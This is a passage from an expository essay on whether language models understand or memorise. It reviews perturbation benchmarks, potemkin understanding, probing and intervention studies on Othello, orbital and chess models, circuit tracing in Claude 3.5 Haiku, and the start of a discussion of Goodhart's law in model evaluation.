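A simpler way to test whether a model has learned a method or memorised answers is to change the details of a familiar problem. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A child who knows the method can solve any version, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that a model had memorised the originals. The researchers reported consistent drops across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

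That conclusion has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, taking into account that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a hard question tends to be hard in every version. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of those eight. A model that gets 12 × 3 right and 4,872 × 36 wrong is bad at arithmetic, but it may still be able to work out which numbers to multiply.

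The new analysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about four points, so a real drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the versions of the questions to which Mirzadeh's group had added irrelevant facts.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, on school mathematics problems before and after their names and numbers were changed. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and the changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one on only 1.8% of the problems. Such tests no longer give much support to the idea that models only memorise.

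*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models by giving them partly worked solutions that contained a planted mathematical mistake. Accuracy fell by 18% on average and by 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, carried the mistake through to its answer without flagging it. Training to predict text could produce this behavior, because text that follows a mistake is often consistent with it.

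In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), all five models got worse at answering questions about the same content when it appeared in languages with fewer resources than English. People also understand less when they read a language they know less well, so the drop looks more like uneven language skill than a failure to grasp the subject.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

Teachers can usually judge from a short exam whether a student understands a concept, even though they can't ask every possible question about it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) say this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for a definition will expose the mistake. A few well-chosen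 questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding people are likely to have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a keystone.

In their formal version, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant string, such as a definition or a poem, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and the set 𝓕ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a minimal set of strings for which

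$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the whole concept. This doesn't follow for a language model, which may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. If a model gets the whole keystone right but gets other questions about the concept wrong, it has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when asked to use one, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme.

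They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where a model's definition was correct, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 27% |
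| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is about twice the share of wrong answers because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that 1 means no better than guessing. A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this makes the results look worse than they are. (The post then halves the other two rates as well, although nobody had doubled them.)

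The post's other objections are better. One is that a definition alone is a poor keystone even for people, because students often memorise definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this, and found that the models' later answers were only modestly better when the keystone also required some correct classifications. Another is that no people took the same items. The researchers argue that the tasks weren't too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they picked those examples to make the point.

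Without human scores, it is hard to say how much of the failure rate reflects the difficulty of the tasks. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three payoff table that repeats no number and has an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Plenty of people who understand Pareto optimality would get that wrong on a first try. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory task of this kind and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the writing tasks in psychology, but each model had only one attempt per concept. Some of the psychology questions asked whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of three psychologists, which a sensible person could disagree with.

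A second procedure avoids this problem by checking whether a model's own answers agree. Each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified what it had written in a separate conversation. Overall, the nine models were inconsistent about 11% of the time. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, was inconsistent in fewer than 2%. The best models now reason this way, so they may be more consistent than most of the models in the study.

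Reasoning helped less in a related check based on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, gave a correct and a subtly incorrect answer to each, and graded the answers. The models graded wrongly 31% of the time on average, and o3-mini did so 33% of the time. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins because one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound, since it misses cases where a model gets something wrong and fails to notice. Some of the wrong grades could be careless mistakes, though, which people who understand a subject also make when they mark exams.

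Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on models from 2026. The closest recent work is *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify a character's state of mind and use it to predict behaviour. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper who picks up a sealed packet doesn't know there is mould inside, but then predict that the shopper will complain about it at the till. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. The gaps between these two scores on that set ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On another set, no gap was larger than 8.5 points, so a model that applies a concept poorly in one format may do well in another.

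In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered definitions of technical terms, and 69 of the false versions fooled every model. Another 78 fooled both of the models that reason step by step, but at least one of the other models rejected them. One of the 78 described a standby component as taking over when a failure occurs but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. A human expert might read the missing words into the sentence too. The errors are harder to excuse when a model noticed the problem in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway.

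*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes that potemkins show a mere illusion of understanding. It argues that a model can have only some of the abilities that go together in a person, such as defining, recognising and producing a haiku, and that such a model may have partial understanding. This describes the results more fairly, but it gives no more reason to expect that a model that can define a haiku can also write one.

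### Failures that hide an ability

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired person can garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Potemkins occur when a model answers some questions well but lacks the competence those answers would indicate in a person. A model can also have an ability that a test fails to bring out.

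*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared two ways of testing what models know about language: measuring the probabilities they assign to text and asking them directly. The probabilities generally showed more knowledge than the answers. For Google's Gemma 3 models, before post-training, the gap in the best-resourced languages was 0.47 for the smallest model but only 0.07 for the largest. Small models may therefore fail partly because they can't handle the question format, and a sceptic who tests only their answers will underestimate what they know.

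The wording around a question can affect a model's answer as much as the question itself. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question. With a short instruction to reason in a fixed structure, Sonnet said "drive" in all 100 trials and noted every time that the car had to be there. With the same instruction inside longer prompts, it said "drive" in none of 20 trials with one prompt and in six of 20 with another. Sonnet evidently had the relevant knowledge, and the longer prompts kept it from using that knowledge.

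However, the experiment didn't include the gift-card question, so it can't show whether the short instruction also made the model recommend driving too often. A prompt can seem to reveal a hidden ability when it has only made a model more cautious. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions with hidden conditions, but on their paired scenarios it made GPT-5.4 no better at telling when a condition applied.

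A language model can also make a change that works but explain it wrongly, or diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked a language model to adjust settings so that programs ran faster, and to explain each choice. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurements matched its explanations only 41% of the time. In one run, it explained its changes as reducing cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. When the model tuned the training of a neural network instead, its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. It once correctly diagnosed unstable training, then applied a remedy that made the error measure 52% worse.

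Chacón Sartori suggests that the model explained the second task better because it could observe the causes more directly. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of settings to choose from. People show the same pattern. Doctors used willow bark against fever long before anyone knew why it worked, and they can diagnose many diseases they can't cure.

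*TempoBench* (2025) reports a similar gap between following a process and explaining it. Leading models simulated the steps of a system with 75% to 96% accuracy. When they had to identify the causes of an outcome, at most 66% of what any model listed was necessary. Models without extended reasoning tended to list too much. Giving models more time to reason made them more selective, but they left out many of the real causes.

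### Proofs that weren't in the training data

The researchers in all of these experiments already knew the right answers, but some of the problems that AI solved in 2026 were still open in mathematics. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture implied that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly (roughly, without creases). The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, confirms the main result.

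These results show that models can do more than repeat or lightly edit what people have written, because nobody had written these proofs. The models also couldn't have found them by combining known steps at random. Such steps, like the lines in Block's stored conversations, can be combined in far too many ways, and almost all the combinations would be useless. Something in the system has to favour steps that lead towards a proof.

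The models probably recombined known ideas, but human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from existing definitions, theorems and techniques. Much of the difficulty is in working out which ones to combine and how. If "recombining" includes that work, then the fact that models recombine ideas is not a reason to deny that they understand mathematics.

It is less clear how much credit belongs to the model itself. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one of every 10,000 attempts, and a checking program rejects the rest. After about 46,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 99%. The accepted proof would be correct, but a user who asked the model for a single answer without a checker would nearly always get a wrong one. Chen and colleagues' advice to specify which system is supposed to understand applies here, because a model combined with a proof checker can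 be much better at mathematics than the model alone.

Success in mathematics is also a poor guide to a model's other abilities. We would expect a person who could disprove a famous conjecture to realise that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Models may not combine these abilities, partly because developers can train them on huge numbers of mathematical problems whose answers a program can check, while few everyday requests can be checked that way. But the model that constructed the exotic spheres is different from the ones that failed the car-wash question. OpenAI has not released it, so outsiders can't test it on that question.

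## Evidence from inside the models

A network that answers correctly may have used a sound method or a shortcut that happened to work. Behavioural tests can distinguish the two only indirectly, through questions on which they would lead to different answers. But researchers can record every number a network computes, change some partway through, and see how the output changes. The numbers are hard to interpret because they come from training and carry no labels.

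### Information and use

Engineers often call any internal state that correlates with something in the input a representation of it. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which most theories have converged. The information condition requires the state to carry reliable information about what it represents. The use condition requires the system to use that information, so that changing the state changes the system's behaviour accordingly. For example, the noise of a car's engine carries information about the car's speed, but nothing in the car uses the noise. The speed signal sent to the cruise control meets both conditions.

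Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys", but a model that went by the nearest noun would choose "is". To find out whether a model represents whether a subject is singular or plural, a researcher records the activity at one layer as the model processes many sentences, then trains a probe to tell which from that activity. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity carries the information. The researcher then removes that information, leaves the rest of the activity as intact as possible, and checks whether the model's verbs still agree with their subjects. Researchers who tried this found that agreement got worse, so the model had been using the information.

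A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too. If a state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. The usual solution is that the state, like the heart, has a function acquired through selection. Its function is to detect flies, so it is wrong when a bee triggers it. A state in a language model can likewise have the function of tracking whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

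Researchers can investigate a model's mistake by probing its internal state and then changing it. If a model writes "The key to the cabinets are", it may have represented the subject as plural. In that case, a probe for the subject's number should read "plural", and changing the state to singular should correct the verb. If the probe reads "singular" and the verb is still wrong, something else caused the error.

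Grammatical number is a property of the text itself. It is harder to tell whether a network can represent what a text describes, and researchers have mostly studied this question with networks trained on data from worlds small enough to specify completely.

### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5, D6", with no rules or description of the board, and the model learned to predict the next square.

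Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have memorised the games it was tested on. When the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activity. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on an untrained network, so the probes were not simply computing the board from the list of moves.

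To test whether the model used its internal representation of the board, the researchers altered the model's activity until the probe showed a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on that altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The alteration reduced errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per position; without it, the model was still predicting moves for the real board. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the model couldn't have relied on anything it had seen.

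These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activity, were wrong at least 20% of the time, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model stored the board simply but with different labels. It recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. They had done worse with "black" and "white" because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, and a weighted sum can't express that combination. Flipping a disc in the model's stored board now only required adding one list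 of numbers to the activity at each layer, and it left an average of 0.10 errors per position.

A probe can therefore miss information that is in the network because the researcher guessed the wrong labels. The main result has also held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

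Millière and Buckner count this as a world model in a minimal sense, because the relations among the internal states mirror those on the board and the model's success depends on the match. This refutes the claim that next-token training can only produce a list of which tokens tend to follow which. But it doesn't show that the model computes everything from the board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler check may be enough, such as whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. Flipping a disc still changed the predicted moves late in the game, however, so the model seems to use some shortcuts alongside the board.

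Later researchers concluded that the model builds its internal board from a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that the model uses this board to try out future moves, as a person does when planning.

### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict sequences also learns the laws behind them, as Newton did. Their test, an inductive bias probe, examines which assumptions guide a network when it learns something new from a few examples.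 It doesn't look at the network's internal activity.

In Othello, the test begins with an invented task. The researchers give every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, so that any two lists of moves leading to the same board have the same label. They train a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists and record its guesses for lists it hasn't seen. Then they invent another set of labels and start again with a fresh copy, 100 times in all. If the network generalises by board, it should make the same guess for two lists that lead to the same board, and its guesses for different boards should often differ. This gives two scores:

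$$R = P(\text{same guess} \mid \text{same board})$$

$$D = 1 - P(\text{same guess} \mid \text{different boards})$$

The researchers rescale R and D so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to score well on both, because one that always output 1 would have a perfect R but an uninformative D.

A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. One with no such training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the network more inclined to generalise by board. The trained network tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. One might expect this from its training, which rewarded it for telling boards apart only when that helped it predict a move.

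This result and the near-perfect linear probes can both hold because they measure different things. A linear probe finds the board if it is easy to read anywhere in the network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues measured what a network relies on when it has few examples. Their results also suggest that training on Othello taught the network something useful about the board. When they trained networks to predict which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello got 96% right, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

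For planets, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). Next, they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

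where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network some of the true forces, had it predict others, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

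The search program will fit some formula to any set of numbers, including noisy guesses, so the odd formulas aren't laws that the network contains. They are mainly evidence that the network's predictions were bad and followed no common rule, which is still a poor result for a network that could predict a planet's position to within a tiny error.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and ten of the force values, and asked them to fill in the rest. The models mostly did badly. However, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law but failed to detect that it applied.

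### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Nothing in the tokens for bins 3,500 and 3,501 marks them as adjacent, so an untrained network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

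The network had learned positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a linear direction in its token representations that matched the true coordinates, and the best fit had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, with the four quarters of the circle in roughly the right places but the detail within each badly scrambled. Since gravity depends on distance, a network that represents positions this poorly has little chance of computing the force correctly.

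The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, though Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into its sun or flies off. They solved this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than tokens.

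The network still didn't learn Newton's law. Its activity encoded the shape of each planet's ellipse almost exactly, which suggests that it was fitting a curve to the past positions and continuing it, as Kepler might have done. Newtonian forces appeared only when the researchers limited the network to the last two positions. Two are enough in Newton's physics, because for a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

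$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms describe the planet continuing in a straight line at its current speed. The last term bends that path towards the star, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so a network that sees only two would benefit from computing the force. The table shows how well linear probes could recover each quantity, measured by R².

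| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the less precise forces. Different models of the world can predict the same data about equally well, so accurate prediction doesn't determine which one a network has learned. That may depend on details such as how many past positions the network is given.

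But Liu and colleagues' evidence for Newtonian forces is weaker than it looks. They relied on linear probes, which test whether the network encodes the forces (the information condition) but not whether it uses them to make its predictions. Their simulated stars all had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. An R² of 0.9 is also fairly high, so the two networks differ in how precisely they encode each quantity, not in whether they encode it.

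It's also fair to say that the ellipse-fitting network understood something. Planets do move in ellipses, and knowing this is more useful for predicting their positions than knowing Newton's law. But it would be little help with a new problem, such as a comet that passes close to two stars, where Newton's law would still apply.

Something similar happens in AI agents that learn by acting. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, and learn to predict the effects of their actions. Some did very well at their tasks even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the other parts of one such agent and had it plan from its predictions alone, the version trained on images did much worse on two of the three tasks.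 In a separate demonstration, a probe could read the machine's current state perfectly even though the predictions of what would happen next were wrong, so a probe of this kind would miss the fault.

### Provoking an illegal move

A network can make legal chess moves nearly all the time without having learned the rules, if the positions that would expose its mistakes are rare. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such positions. They trained 24 models, each with 86 million weights, using different collections of games and training methods. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

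Each model then played black against a program that chose, from all its legal moves, the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this program. A model is sound if it never breaks the rules after any legal sequence of moves, and none of the 24 models was sound.

A model trained on 16 million games between people seemed more robust, as the program succeeded in only about 39% of games. But those games had started from openings in the training data. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 30 random legal moves by each side, the rate rose to 86%. The model's tendency to steer games into familiar positions had apparently protected it.

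Soundness is a very strict standard. A person who had to play from a list of moves, without seeing a board, would also make an illegal move sooner or later, especially against an opponent who was trying to cause one. That wouldn't mean the person didn't know the rules. Many of the models, however, became suddenly unreliable once a game ran longer than any in their training data. This is stronger evidence that they hadn't learned the rules, since the rules of chess don't change after a certain number of moves.

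Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the models used the boards that probes can read. An attack that chose moves to make the probe misread the board was not very effective at causing illegal moves. With the model trained on human games, only about a fifth of the illegal moves the attack caused would have been legal on the board the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too, so the model usually had the information it needed to reject the move.

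This result can be reconciled with the Othello experiments, in which changing the board changed the moves. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished computing its move, while the successful Othello interventions started earlier. A chess model might also use the board in its middle layers and merely carry a copy of it to the end. Their experiment is good evidence that the last-layer copy does little, but it is only weak evidence about the rest of the network.

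### Tracing the steps of a language model

Commercial language models are much harder to study, since nobody can write down the complete state of the world they were trained on. Researchers instead try to follow how a model gets from a particular prompt to its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of features that each respond mainly to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For each prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others, then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to check the graph.

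In the simplest example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin, which a model could have learned from texts that mention both cities, wouldn't explain that change. The step through Texas meets both the information condition and the use condition.

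The second example is about planning. The researchers gave Claude a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude had written the first word of that line, whereas a system that only looked one word ahead would have to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which didn't rhyme.

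Training to predict the next token can reward this sort of planning, because working out the rhyme early makes the words before it easier to predict. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared several other language models and found planning circuits (parts of the network that carry out planning) similar to those in Claude Haiku.

The third example concerns whether a network completes sums such as "37 + 48 =" from memory or by having learned to add. For 36 + 59, Haiku did something in between. One group of features estimated that the answer was somewhere near 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together, these give 95. The model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits and combined them with an estimate. When Lindsey and colleagues altered the features for the last digits, the last digit of the answer changed.

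This differs from the addition taught in schools, but it is still a method rather than a list of stored answers, because it works for pairs of numbers that did not appear together in the model's training data. It fails when the estimate is off by more than about five, since the nearest number with the right last digit is then wrong. Estimates probably get worse as numbers get longer.

When asked how it had solved an addition problem, Claude said that it had added the units, carried the 1 and added the tens. *how a llm thinks*, a blog post about the research, describes this as a lack of metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking. This is a good reason not to trust a model's account of its own methods, but not a good reason to say that the model can't add. People can recognise a face or keep their balance on a bicycle without being able to describe how they do it, and they often give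 confident but wrong explanations.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, so they look for internal structures that make those connections.

At the first level, called conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. The feature was most active only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

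This shows that the feature affects what Claude says, but ten times the normal maximum is far outside the network's usual range, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Claude normally uses the feature. Swapping Texas for California is better evidence, because the change was much less extreme and the rest of the computation still made sense.

At the second level, state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. For example, it might link its feature for Michael Jordan to its feature for basketball players instead of only storing a likely string of words. The Othello model's internal board also fits this level because it changes with every move.

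At the third level, principled understanding, a model finds a rule that unites many facts. The clearest cases come from grokking, in which a small network suddenly stops relying on memorised answers. Researchers discovered it by accident when one of them went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. Long after memorising its training examples, the network abruptly began to get new ones right. Networks that grok usually also become simpler inside, as if they had replaced a long list with a short rule.

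In one such case, Neel Nanda and other researchers worked out the rule. They had trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with standard identities from trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

A full turn brings a hand back to where it started, so the answer automatically wraps round after 113. In terms of the falling-objects example, this network had changed from LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION.

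Large language models don't seem to make such a clean switch. Beckmann and Queloz stress that principled mechanisms coexist with memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb, and that any of them may contribute to a given answer. Millière and Buckner describe how language models can develop a circuit for checking whether a conclusion follows from two premises, whatever the premises are about, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it. For example, if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, it follows that penguins can fly. A model may reject this valid argument because penguins can't in fact fly, a mistake people also make.

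Finding a principled mechanism in a model is therefore not enough to show that the mechanism produced a particular answer. This may help explain why a model can solve hard problems and fail easy ones that seem to need the same knowledge. A person who has learned a general rule usually notices, at least after a moment's thought, when a habit conflicts with it, whereas a network may have nothing that reliably gives the rule priority.

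Someone could accept all of these findings and still deny that models understand. Searle, for instance, would call every circuit another formal rule for handling symbols, and no experiment of this kind could change that. The findings do count against the more common view that a language model contains only statistics about which words occur together. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly argues that critics who infer mere memorisation from the simplicity of the training task misunderstand what optimisation can produce.

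### How far the methods reach

A probe can be accurate without detecting the property it was meant to detect. Millière and Buckner describe an attempt to locate a representation of truth inside language models. Researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on the negations of the same statements. Adding "not" should have reversed the output of a probe that detected truth, but the probes did worse than chance on the negations. They may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth in such datasets, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

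Interventions guard against this mistake, but removing one piece of information may damage others stored in the same activity. If the removal has no effect, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. The clearest results come from interventions where researchers predict a specific new answer, such as "Sacramento", because general damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce it.

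Circuit tracing is also slow and selective. According to Anthropic (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and the method captures just part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers also group related features by hand, so they may see the patterns they expect. The published examples are good evidence that mechanisms such as planning exist in a language model, but they don't show how often a model uses them. The prompts that researchers couldn't explain might involve messier mechanisms, or ones that the method can't represent.

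Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even in 2024, and newer models write long stretches of reasoning before they answer. A graph of how a model chooses one token covers very little of that process. Vafa and colleagues' test is also limited, because researchers must specify the correct world model in advance and then retrain the network many times. Vafa and colleagues could do this for Othello, but not for commercial models, because they didn't have access to the weights.

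For now, someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction can't trace the model's circuits to see whether the reply came from a general mechanism or a shortcut. Simpler internal signals may still give some warning that an answer is likely to be wrong, without anyone having to work out how the model arrived at it.

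## How training and testing reward the appearance of understanding

A company choosing between versions of a language model can't trace the circuits behind every answer, so it compares raters' preferences and test scores, and its customers mostly do the same. Ratings and scores are both proxies for what people want from a model. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to get worse once people aim at it, therefore applies to both, but it doesn't explain why this happens or how bad it gets.

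### Four ways a proxy fails

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a test score S is the sum of understanding U and noise N, which covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a familiar choice of questions. Measure all three from their averages, and suppose that U and N are independent and normally distributed. The expected understanding of a model that scores s is then

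$$E[U \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}\, s$$

If understanding and noise have equal variance, a model that scores s points above average has an expected understanding s/2 points above average. For a model that scores 20 points above average, the expected split is 10 points from understanding and 10 from noise. A buyer who picks the top scorer should expect it to understand less than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice.

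When a model is picked for its high test score, some of that score is probably luck, so its understanding is likely to be less far above average than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, calls this problem, known as regressional Goodhart, the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the test is can correct for it. The correction can change the ranking when some tests are noisier than others. Suppose understanding and test noise are normally distributed with equal variance, and one model scores 20 points above average. Its expected understanding is 10 points above average. If a second model scores only 15 points above average, but on a test with a quarter of the noise variance, its expected understanding is 12 points above average, so it ranks higher.

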